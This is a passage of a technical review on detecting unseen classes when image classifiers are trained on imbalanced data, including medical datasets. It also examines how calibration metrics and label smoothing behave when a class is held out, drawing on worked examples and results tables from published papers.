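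Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, examined the mistakes of three detectors on the unbalanced CIFAR-10. The known images that the detectors flagged as unseen came disproportionately from tail classes. When the detectors accepted an unseen image as known, the classifier usually assigned it to a head class. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, found both kinds of error on an unbalanced CIFAR-100, even in a network with a separate output for outliers.

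### The ImOOD account

Liu and colleagues' framework, ImOOD, describes both errors with one formula. It starts with two learned quantities. The detector estimates P(known | x), the probability that an input belongs to any known class, and the classifier estimates P(y | x, known), the probability of class y if the input is known. The derivation has three steps:

1. Multiply the two quantities to get the probability that the input belongs to known class y.
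2. Divide by the class's frequency P(y), which removes the advantage of common classes, and multiply by a scaling factor γ_y(x). This factor allows for differences between what the model learns about a class from balanced and from unbalanced data.
3. Add up the results for all known classes.

The sum is the probability of being known that a detector trained on balanced data would give:

P_bal(known | x) = β(x) × P(known | x),

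β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) × P(y | x, known) / P(y).

The bias term β(x) measures how much imbalance has distorted the learned probability. With K classes of equal size, P(y) and γ_y(x) are both 1/K, so β(x) is 1 and the learned probability is not distorted.

Take the same two classes, with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and treat the scaling factor as a constant 1/2. Suppose the classifier gives a tail image probabilities of 0.20 for the head class and 0.80 for the tail class. Then

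β = ½ × (0.20/0.9 + 0.80/0.1) = 4.11.

For an unseen image with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, β is 0.78. If the detector initially finds the unseen image more likely to be known, the correction can reverse the order:

| Image | β | Learned probability of being known | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail class | 4.11 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Unseen | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Treating the scaling factor as constant can produce impossible probabilities. If the learned probability for the tail image were 0.30 instead of 0.20, the corrected one would be 1.23. When class frequencies are the only difference between the balanced and unbalanced data, Bayes' rule applies this β to the odds of being known, not to the probability. Odds of 0.30/0.70 would become 1.76, which is a probability of 0.64. The factor that scales the probability therefore has to vary with the input to keep the result valid.

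A constant factor didn't work well in practice either. Liu and colleagues tried several versions on the unbalanced CIFAR-10:

| Scaling factor | AUROC (%) | Area under the precision-recall curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| Constant | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| Learned for each class | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Learned for each class and input | 92.2 | 91.9 |

The constant factor made both measures worse than no correction, but a learned factor improved both. These results are stronger evidence for the method than for the formula, because the network can learn whatever factor reduces its training loss. Letting the factor vary with the input added only 0.2 points of AUROC.

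Liu and colleagues apply the correction during training, not to finished scores. The correction pushes the detector to give tail examples a higher probability of being known, and to give a lower one to outliers that the classifier assigns to head classes. After training, the detector works without β or the scaling factor.

### Correcting the scores of a trained model

Jiang and colleagues' method needs no retraining. They argue that MSP has the wrong idea of what an unfamiliar input looks like. MSP is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, but if an unseen input carries no information about the known classes, an exact classifier would output the class frequencies. They therefore measure how far the output departs from those frequencies. For MSP, the corrected familiarity is

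maxᵢ (pᵢ − πᵢ),

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i and πᵢ is its share of the training data. In the earlier example, the unseen image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0, and the tail image with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.4. The correction puts them in the right order.

Subtracting each class's baseline probability can also create new mistakes. A head-class image with a probability of 0.99 scores only 0.09, because the head class has a baseline of 0.9. An unseen image that slightly resembles the tail class might have probabilities of 0.75 for the head class and 0.25 for the tail class. It scores 0.15, because the tail class has a baseline of only 0.1, and is therefore rated more familiar than the head-class image.

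For scores that do not explicitly compare the output with equal probabilities, Jiang and colleagues multiply the familiarity by

1 − cos(p, π),

where cos is the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the class frequencies. Inputs whose outputs resemble the class frequencies then look less familiar.

The corrections were tested on a very unbalanced subset of ImageNet. The unseen images came from one dataset of plants, one of textures and two of scenes. One of the four scores, GradNorm, measures the size of the gradient of the divergence between the model's output and equal probabilities for every class.

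| Score | Correction | Average AUROC before (%) | Average AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Subtract frequencies | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| ODIN | Multiply by similarity term | 60.7 | 77.7 |
| Energy | Multiply by similarity term | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| GradNorm | Compare with frequencies | 71.3 | 76.1 |

MSP probably gained little because, with 1,000 classes, even a large class has a small share of the data, so subtracting that share barely changes the score.

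Jiang and colleagues calculated GradNorm's AUROC separately for head classes, with more than 100 training images each, and tail classes, with fewer than 20. On one set of scenes, the correction raised the tail AUROC from 71.6% to 78.5% but lowered the head AUROC from 68.9% to 61.7%. Tail AUROC also rose and head AUROC fell on the other set of scenes, while both improved on plants and textures.

Before the correction, GradNorm's AUROC was higher for tail classes than for head classes on three of the four datasets. But when separate thresholds were set to accept 95% of the known images in each group, the tail-class threshold accepted more unseen images on all four. This suggests that some tail images scored much like unseen ones, even though tail images as a whole did not. The tail-class error therefore depends on which score is used and may not show in the AUROC.

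### Training with outliers

Most methods designed for unbalanced data train on additional outliers. Ordinary outlier exposure teaches the network to give each outlier the same probability for every known class. Some later methods used the class frequencies as the target instead, but Miao and colleagues warn that this can strengthen the bias towards head classes. They propose an extra output that learns to recognise outliers directly.

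The extra output alone raised the AUROC on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 only from 89.8% to 89.9%. Miao and colleagues' full method, COCL, reached 93.3% by also pulling tail examples towards a learned representative of their class and away from outliers, pushing outliers away from head examples, and adjusting the logits for class size after training. Wang and colleagues' earlier method, PASCL, separates outliers only from tail examples, so it addresses just one of the two errors.

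The table gives the AUROC in per cent on the unbalanced versions of three datasets. The first five rows come from Liu and colleagues' comparison, and the last two from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | Year | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2016 | 72.3 | 61.0 | 53.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 2018 | 89.8 | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| PASCL | 2022 | 91.0 | 73.3 | 68.0 |
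| COCL | 2023 | 93.3 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| COCL with ImOOD | 2024 | 93.6 | 78.5 | 75.8 |
| Refined separate class learning | 2025 | 93.5 | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| Inter-sample information | 2025 | 97.4 | 85.1 | 74.8 |

Outlier exposure reached 96.7% with balanced CIFAR-10 data, so COCL recovered about half of the performance lost to imbalance and the smaller training set. MSP reached only 85.9% with balanced data, so much of the improvement in the table comes from training on outliers.

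Small differences between scores from different papers mean little, because even the same method's score varies between papers. COCL's AUROC on ImageNet is 73.9% in Liu and colleagues' tests but 72.1% and 69.9% in the two 2025 papers. FPR95 is even harder to compare because these papers do not all define it the same way.

### What the 2025 methods add

Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, made two changes to methods like COCL. The first concerns the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly training pulls similar examples together and pushes others apart. A lower temperature has a stronger effect. Earlier methods used one temperature for all classes, while Feng and colleagues set it by

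τ_c = τ × [1 − √(e/E) × √n̂_c],

where τ is the starting temperature, e the current epoch, E the total number of epochs, and n̂_c the size of class c after rescaling. With the class sizes of the unbalanced CIFAR-10, the temperature falls by about 90% for airplanes but only 9% for trucks. The biggest change is therefore a stronger push between outliers and the largest classes.

The other change is to choose outliers instead of drawing them at random. Feng and colleagues sort the outliers into those that resemble head classes, those that resemble tail classes and those in between. Training uses a mixture for the first three quarters of the epochs, then only the in-between group. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, choosing outliers alone raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 75.3%, the new temperatures alone raised it to 75.2%, and both together to 76.1%.

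Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used information from similar images to improve each image's features. They extracted features with a pretrained network, linked each image to its nearest neighbours, and trained a second network that combines the features of linked images. This can help a tail class because the second network no longer has to learn its few examples in isolation. Accuracy on the rarer half of the CIFAR-10 classes was 88.8%, compared with 62.8% for outlier exposure.

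The method depends heavily on pretraining:

| Version, on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 89.8 |
| From scratch, with linked images | 84.3 |
| Pretrained network | 91.4 |
| Pretrained, with linked images | 96.3 |
| Pretrained, with linked images and adjusted activations | 97.4 |

Linking images worsened the performance of the network trained from scratch, presumably because images with poor features get the wrong neighbours. Udayangani and colleagues also link the test images to one another, with known and unseen images in the same graph. An image's score can then depend on which other images are in the test set, so the result may not apply to a clinic that examines one image at a time.

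### Direct evidence on held-out classes

The CIFAR benchmarks mostly test detectors on images from other datasets, some of which are easy to detect. Feng and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 98.4% on house numbers but 86.5% on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like those in CIFAR-10. The ImageNet benchmark is closer to a test with held-out classes because its unseen images come from 1,000 other classes in the same larger collection. AUROCs are much lower on this benchmark, but the classifiers are also less accurate, so the similarity of the unseen classes is probably not the only reason.

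Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) provide more direct evidence in *MARVEL*. They held out groups of classes from three medical datasets and gave the remaining classes an imbalance ratio of 50. Their method trains three classifiers on shared features, one favouring head classes, one treating classes evenly and one favouring tail classes. Another output layer on the same features distinguishes known images from outliers. The training outliers were everyday photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

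The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over seven seeds. In the last two columns, the unseen images are everyday photographs from another dataset.

| Medical dataset | Outlier exposure, held-out classes | COCL, held-out classes | MARVEL, held-out classes | COCL, photographs | MARVEL, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 53.6 | 53.2 | 59.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ISIC 2019 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
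| Tissue slides | 61.0 | 52.4 | 69.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

COCL detected everyday photographs almost perfectly but was close to chance on the held-out diseases and tissues. On the tissue slides it did worse than ordinary outlier exposure, although it was designed for unbalanced data. These detectors seem to have learned to recognise the everyday photographs they were trained on rather than unfamiliar diseases. MARVEL was better on held-out classes in all three datasets, but its results there were still weak.

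Anudeep and Sundaresan used one fixed split of the classes, so a different choice of held-out classes might change the ranking. Their class list for ISIC 2019 also puts melanoma among both the known and the held-out classes, which makes the results for that dataset less reliable. They did not repeat the test with balanced training data, so we can't tell from the low scores how much harm the imbalance did.

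### Testing for the two errors in a fold

Detectors should still mistake tail classes for unseen ones in leave-one-class-out tests, because the error starts with how the model represents its known classes, and changing the source of the unseen images does not give the tail classes more training data. It is less certain that they will still mistake unseen images for head classes. A held-out class may resemble one particular known class, and the classifier may then choose that class even if it is rare. For instance, squamous cell carcinoma might look like actinic keratosis rather than a mole.

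This also weakens the case for Jiang and colleagues' correction. They assume that unseen inputs are independent of the known classes, which is reasonable for textures but often wrong for a held-out disease. If the held-out disease resembles a tail class, the correction could make it look more familiar, which would make it harder to detect.

An experimenter can check for the head-class error by counting how often the classifier assigns each known class to held-out examples that the detector accepts as known. Class size is the likely cause if these counts roughly follow the training frequencies in every fold, while resemblance is more likely if they concentrate on a class similar to the held-out one.

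To measure the effect of imbalance itself, the experimenter can repeat Jiang and colleagues' equal-size comparison within a fold. With melanoma held out of ISIC 2019, the smallest of the seven remaining classes has 239 images, so a balanced training set could have at most 7 × 239 = 1,673 images. The experimenter would train one classifier on this set and another on 1,673 images with the original class proportions, including about 1,035 moles and 19 dermatofibromas. Setting aside test images would reduce these counts somewhat. Both classifiers would be tested on the same images. They would be weaker than one trained on all the data, but the difference between them would come from the class proportions, not the amount of data. Any auxiliary outliers would have to be the same in both runs and exclude melanoma.

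## What can calibration measures show when a class is missing?

When a calibrated classifier is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. A classifier can't be calibrated on a held-out class because it has no output for that class, so every prediction it makes on those examples is wrong and any confidence is too high. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues therefore count these predictions as failures by definition in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022).

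On examples from the held-out class alone, expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average confidence, because the accuracy is zero. Even an ideal classifier can't reach an ECE of zero on these examples, because with seven known classes the top probability is always at least 1/7, or about 0.14.

### Mixing known and held-out examples

If a test set contains both groups, its ECE depends on how many held-out examples it includes. When the known examples are perfectly calibrated at every level of confidence,

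ECE = p × c,

where p is the prevalence and c is the average confidence on held-out examples. With c = 0.6, the ECE is 0.06 at 10% prevalence and 0.30 at 50%. In the ISIC 2019 folds described earlier, prevalence ranged from 5% with dermatofibroma held out to 84% with moles held out. The same average confidence of 0.6 would give an ECE of 0.03 in one fold and 0.50 in the other.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, measured how missing classes affect temperature scaling, a common calibration method. It divides all of a classifier's logits by one constant, chosen on validation data. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes known, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.069 to 0.011. When they trained on six random classes and tested on all ten, it reduced the ECE only from 0.346 to 0.230. The constant is chosen using only examples of known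 classes, so it isn't fitted to the missing ones. But the 0.230 also depends on the choice to hold out four of the ten classes. It isn't exactly p × c, because this classifier could answer "unknown" when its top probability was low, and so be right about some held-out images.

Errors in the two groups can also cancel. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every image:

| Images | Number | Correct | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
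|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 800 | 720 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Held-out | 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Together | 900 | 720 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The classifier is underconfident on known images and badly overconfident on held-out ones, but these errors cancel, so the combined ECE is zero. The stated 80% confidence is reliable on average only when one-ninth of the images are unseen, and even then the classifier's output does not identify them.

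Making a classifier less confident, as label smoothing usually does, can raise or lower the combined ECE on known and held-out examples, depending on the test set. Reporting the ECE on known examples and the average confidence on held-out examples separately is better, because neither depends on the proportion of held-out examples in the test set.

### Poor calibration on tail classes

Large classes dominate ECE on the known examples, just as they dominate AUROC. Suppose a classifier predicts the head class 900 times with an overconfidence of 0.02, a middle class 90 times with 0.10, and a tail class 10 times with 0.50. The ECE is 0.018 + 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.032. When this classifier predicts the tail class with 90% confidence, it is right only 40% of the time, but eliminating the tail class's overconfidence would only lower the ECE to 0.027.

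The usual remedy is class-wise ECE. *Socrates Loss* (2026) recommends it because large classes can hide poor calibration on small ones. For each known class k, one sorts all N examples into bins by the probability they received for class k, whether or not it was the top class. Then

class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (|Bₘₖ| / N) × |freq(Bₘₖ) − conf(Bₘₖ)|,

where K is the number of known classes, Bₘₖ is bin m for class k, conf is the average probability of class k in the bin, and freq is the share of its examples that really belong to class k.

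Averaging calibration error over classes gives every class the same weight, but a rare class still has little influence. If the classifier always assigns zero probability to a class with 1% of the examples, the error for that class is only 0.01, compared with 0.50 for a class with half the examples.

Class-wise ECE also can't exceed 2/K, where K is the number of known classes, so its maximum falls from 0.20 with ten classes to 0.02 with a hundred. The limit holds because the error for a class is at most its share of the examples plus its average predicted probability, and each of these sums to 1 across the classes. This probably explains why class-wise ECE was lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025). The paper suggests that errors average out better over 100 classes, but absolute errors can't cancel each other. Class-wise ECE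 is therefore only comparable between tests with the same number of known classes.

A more direct check is to take only the predictions of one class and measure, for example, how often the classifier is right when it predicts "dermatofibroma" with 80% confidence. It is important to group examples by predicted class, not true class. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, instead grouped by true label when they tested models that predict 25 medical conditions in intensive-care patients. For a model combining patient records with chest X-rays, the average ECE was 2.1% overall, but 49.2% among patients who had the condition and 8.9% among those who did not. They concluded that the overall figure hides severe miscalibration.

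But a perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern. If 10% of patients have a condition and the model gives everyone a probability of 10%, the ECE is zero. Yet the probability is 90 percentage points too low for patients with the condition and 10 points too high for the others. These errors arise because the model can't tell the two groups apart, not because it is miscalibrated. Similarly, average confidence on a held-out class describes how the classifier responds to that class, not an error that better calibration could remove.

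### Bins and small samples

Calibration error estimates for a tail class are also biased upwards. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that noise makes ECE positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If ten predictions each have a true 80% chance of being right, often seven or nine will be correct, and either result makes ECE positive. The table gives the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence is always about 0.8, with the predictions divided equally among the bins.

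| Predictions | One bin | Five bins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A tail class with ten predictions will look worse calibrated than a head class with a thousand, even if both are perfectly calibrated. One way to make the comparison fair is to draw many random samples of ten head-class predictions, calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) of each sample, and check whether the tail class's ECE is unusually high compared with these values.

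Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that with unlimited data, binning can only make the calibration error look smaller. Sampling noise tends to make it look larger. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates the two effects and concludes that the ECE from a finite test set is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average. In the simulations of *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size, so a number that suits the whole test set is probably too large for a tail class.

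Some researchers compute ECE using bins with equal numbers of examples instead of equal widths. This avoids nearly empty bins and divides up the crowded region near 100% confidence, where equal-width bins put most predictions together. It doesn't change each class's weight in the result, because ECE weights each bin by its number of examples. Every example has the same weight under either scheme, so a class with 90% of the examples keeps 90% of the weight. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) is therefore too optimistic in arguing that equal-count bins stop head-class predictions from dominating the result on unbalanced data.

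The Brier score needs no bins. For one example it is

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The score for a test set is the average over its examples, and lower is better. Unlike ECE, it penalises predictions that are honest but useless. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero on a balanced test set, because its confidence and accuracy are both 0.1. Its Brier score is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, while a perfect classifier would score 0.

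*Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) reports a very similar case, in which several classifiers trained on ten classes with an imbalance ratio of 30 had a low ECE on a balanced test set but Brier scores close to 0.9. They had learned little and were appropriately unsure, so someone comparing them by ECE alone might have thought they had succeeded. However, the Brier score gives each example equal weight, so the head classes dominate it too when the test set is unbalanced.

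### The probability of being unseen

Calibration can also be measured for a detector that estimates the probability that an input belongs to no known class, not only for the classifier's confidence in a known class. The detector is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the inputs that receive a probability of 30% belong to no known class. Its estimate can be right for an example from the held-out class, whereas any class the classifier predicts for that example is wrong.

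Softmax outputs do not directly provide a probability that an input belongs to an unseen class. Lyu and colleagues calculated one for their Brier scores by multiplying 1 − pₖ over all the known classes. With six known classes, this product is at most (5/6)⁶ = 0.33, reached when every class has a probability of 1/6. Adding classes raises the maximum only slightly, and never above 0.37. A detector using this formula therefore cannot rate any input as more likely unseen than known.

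A better approach is to fit a curve that converts detection scores into probabilities, using validation data that include a second held-out class. The main difficulty is that the fitted probabilities reflect the prevalence in those data, which is usually far higher than in use. If p is the prevalence in the validation data, q the prevalence in use and u the fitted probability, the corrected probability is

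u′ = u(q/p) / [u(q/p) + (1 − u)(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Suppose half the validation examples are unseen, but only 1% of inputs will be unseen in use. An input with a fitted probability of 0.80 then has a corrected probability of

0.80 × 0.02 / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 1.98) = 0.039.

An apparently strong warning becomes a 4% chance. If q were 10%, it would be 31%.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the general version from Bayes' theorem. One multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then divides by the total so the probabilities add up to one. If "unseen" is added as a class, this can also correct for a clinic where melanomas are more common and moles less common than in the training data. Class weighting also changes the probabilities, so the old shares may differ from those in the dataset.

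Correcting for prevalence doesn't repair a poorly fitted probability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log odds stays the same size. If the fitted probability is 0.80 but should be 0.50, the odds are four times too high. Correcting to 1% prevalence gives a probability of 0.039 instead of 0.010. The error in the probability shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 3, but the odds are still four times too high.

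The formula also assumes that only the proportions change. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) defines this kind of shift as one in which the features within each class keep the same distribution. That may be roughly true for known diseases, but it rarely is for the unseen group, because the next new disease will not look like the one held out for validation. An experimenter can measure the resulting error by fitting the curve with one disease held out and testing it with another. If the curve fitted with melanoma held out is badly wrong for dermatofibroma, changing q will not correct it.

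It is sometimes possible to estimate how often examples from missing classes will appear in use. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the number of examples. If 40 species appear exactly once among 10,000 labelled photographs, the chance that the next photograph shows a new species is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%, because each of those 40 photographs would have shown a new species if it had come last.

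The number of classes that appear exactly once can be used to estimate how often unseen classes occur when a dataset keeps every case, as a species-identification app does if it records every photograph. The method fails for a curated dataset such as ISIC 2019, in which every disease has at least 239 images. Because no disease appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though clinics see many diseases that the organisers left out.

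### Good calibration with poor detection

Jaeger and colleagues emphasise that calibration and detection are separate properties. A classifier that gives every input a confidence of 0.8 and classifies 80% of known inputs correctly is perfectly calibrated on those inputs, but its AUROC for detecting unseen inputs is 0.5. A classifier can also be very overconfident on a held-out class and have an AUROC of 1, as long as it is more confident on every known input than on any input from that class.

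Jaeger and colleagues' experiments on photographs of house numbers also show that a poorly calibrated score can still detect missing classes. In an ordinary test, the ECE of a small network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 0.02. When they held out a random 40% of the digit classes, it rose to 0.34, but MSP still separated held-out images from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 93.9%.

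Rescaling a detector's final scores can improve calibration without affecting detection. If the rescaling is strictly increasing, every pair of inputs keeps its order, so AUROC, average precision and FPR95 stay the same. The prevalence correction is one such rescaling, provided it changes only the share of unseen inputs.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it acts on the logits before softmax. It never changes which class comes top, but with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP:

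| Logits | MSP before scaling | MSP at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, −20 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The second input has the higher MSP before scaling and the lower MSP afterwards. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower the AUROC of MSP, but the temperature is chosen to fit the known classes, so any improvement in detection is a side effect.

In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) compare ten methods by ECE on CIFAR-10 and by AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the unseen data, averaging over three seeds. The table shows six of these methods. Their own classifier, VOLTA, compares an image's features with one learned prototype per class, and they calibrate it with temperature scaling after training. SWAG averages predictions over several sets of network weights, and the hyperbolic classifier measures distances to its prototypes in a curved space.

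| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 0.010 | 0.802 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.019 | 0.842 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.777 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.045 | 0.856 |
| Hyperbolic classifier | 0.092 | 0.861 |
| SWAG | 0.094 | 0.798 |

A method's ECE is a poor guide to how well it detects unseen classes. Of the ten methods Ray and Srivastava compared, VOLTA had the best calibration but only the fifth-best AUROC, while the hyperbolic classifier had the best AUROC and the second-worst ECE. Their results don't support the fundamental trade-off they see between calibration and detection. Monte Carlo dropout came second on calibration and third on detection, and the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC over all ten methods is only 0.28, which could easily be due to chance.

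The comparison between VOLTA and the other methods is also uneven, because VOLTA used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the others used a small network trained on CIFAR-10. VOLTA also calculates its detection score with a fixed temperature of 0.1 rather than the temperature that calibrates its class probabilities, so the calibration and detection results in its row come from different outputs of the same model.

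Ray and Srivastava's test on Tiny ImageNet is closer to leave-one-class-out evaluation. They treated the first 100 classes as known and the other 100 as unseen. VOLTA's ECE of 0.026 looks excellent, but its AUROC was 0.57, barely above chance. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG did no better, at 0.55 and 0.56. One likely reason is that VOLTA classified only 42.5% of the known images correctly. A calibrated classifier with that accuracy must be unsure about most known images, so it can't be much less sure about unseen ones. The result also comes from a single split of the classes.

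Calibration on the known classes does not determine a classifier's confidence on a class it never saw. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) argues that a classifier trained with a standard loss on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated, so classifiers with lower test error should be closer to perfect calibration. If low confidence signals a new class, stronger classifiers should then detect new classes better. This last step is weak because unlimited data from the known classes would make confidence accurate only on those classes. Stronger classifiers may still detect new classes better because they have learned better features, in which case calibration is not the cause.

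Whether calibration matters depends on how people will use the scores. A system that only flags unfamiliar images needs a good ranking and a threshold, and Jaeger and colleagues note that one can set the threshold on validation data without calibrated scores. But a dermatologist deciding whether a 4% chance of an unknown disease justifies a biopsy needs that probability to be accurate.

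## What does label smoothing change?

Label smoothing trains a classifier to assign slightly less than full probability to the labeled class, and it often improves accuracy and calibration. But in experiments that changed only the smoothing, it made the classifier's confidence less reliable for detecting unfamiliar images and wrong answers. Those experiments did not hold out classes, so they are only indirect evidence of how smoothing would affect a leave-one-class-out test.

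### The smoothed targets

An ordinary classifier learns from a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. With smoothing of strength α and K known classes, the target for class k is

tₖ = (1 − α) × yₖ + α/K,

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With seven known classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.9 + 0.1/7 = 0.914 and each other class gets 0.1/7 = 0.014.

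With these targets, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.914/0.014) = ln 64 = 4.16, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Widening the gap beyond 4.16 raises the loss, whereas with ordinary targets a wider gap always lowers it.

The gap depends on the number of known classes, which changes when a class is held out:

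| Known classes | Target for the true class | Target for each other class | Ideal logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 3.61 |
| 7 | 0.914 | 0.014 | 4.16 |
| 8 | 0.9125 | 0.0125 | 4.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 9.11 |

All eight ISIC 2019 folds have seven known diseases, so label smoothing gives them the same target values. The final classifier has eight known diseases, so its logits should be slightly further apart. A threshold set on logits or energy scores in the folds may therefore need adjusting for the final classifier.

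Smoothing lowers confidence, but in principle it does not change the ranking of predictions. If the top class has a true probability of p, a seven-class network that fits its smoothed targets perfectly outputs 0.9p + 0.014. A probability of 0.95 becomes 0.87 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55, so the order stays the same. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that this holds only where the network fits the data well. The ranking is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a held-out class, because the network was never trained on it.

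### Better calibration with worse detection

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained the same kind of network with different smoothing strengths (α) on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured how well each network detected images from other datasets. As α increased, ECE fell to a minimum and then rose. AUROC was highest without smoothing and kept falling as α increased. For the networks trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply once α passed the value with the lowest ECE.

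Accuracy at the lowest ECE was always higher than without smoothing. An experimenter who looked only at the known classes would therefore have seen accuracy and calibration improve, but missed the harm to detection.

Lee and Cheon explain the harm by rewriting the smoothed loss as

(1 − α) × H(y, p) + α × H(u, p),

where H is the cross-entropy loss, y the ordinary target, p the network's output and u an equal probability for every class. The second term is the one that outlier exposure applies to outliers. Smoothing applies it to known images, so the network learns to treat them a little like outliers. This is a fair description of the loss, but it does not fully explain the fall in AUROC, because lowering every confidence by the same rule would leave the ranking unchanged.

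Their other experiment shows that soft targets are not always harmful. They first used outlier exposure to train a "teacher" network, then trained a "student" on known images only, with the teacher's probabilities as part of its targets. The teacher had an AUROC of 94.2% on house numbers and the student 94.5%, although the student had never seen an outlier. On CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 75.6% for the teacher and 76.6% for an ordinary network.

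A likely reason for the difference is that a teacher's targets vary from image to image. For a photograph of a truck, the teacher might give more probability to automobile than to frog, while smoothing gives both the same amount. But in a leave-one-class-out test, the probabilities of a teacher trained on all eight diseases may reveal information about the held-out one, so each fold needs its own teacher, trained without that disease.

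### Why wrong answers become relatively more confident

Xia and colleagues studied selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer and should do so when it would be wrong. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third on Cityscapes, where the network labels every pixel of a street scene. Only the smoothing strength differed between runs of the same network.

Label smoothing slightly reduced the ImageNet models' error rate when they had to answer for every image. But it made MSP worse at detecting wrong answers, and stronger smoothing did more harm. When the models were allowed errors on only 1% of the images they answered, the smoothed ones had to decline almost every image.

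The explanation comes from how training moves the top logit. Let p be the true probability that the model's answer is right and q the probability the model gives it. Without smoothing, training pushes the top logit up in proportion to p − q. With smoothing, the push is (1 − α)p + α/K − q. Smoothing therefore adds a downward push of

α × (p − 1/K).

With seven classes and α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of 0.081 on the top logit when the answer is 95% likely to be right, but only 0.036 when it is 50% likely. At 10%, the added push is slightly upward. If a network is equally confident about an easy image and a misleading one, smoothing therefore pushes the easy image's top logit down more, leaving the misleading image with relatively high confidence.

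The trained networks fit this account. Among predictions with the same MSP, the smoothed network's top logit tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The ordinary network's top logit differed little between the two.

Xia and colleagues also tested unfamiliar-looking images by mixing 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. They accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSP and counted the errors. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, a standard image network:

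| Smoothing strength | Sketches accepted | Wrong answers on them | Error rate, sketches | Error rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 74 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 27.4% | 3.8% |

The error rate on accepted sketches rose less for a vision transformer, from 6.3% without smoothing to 11.9% at a smoothing strength of 0.1.

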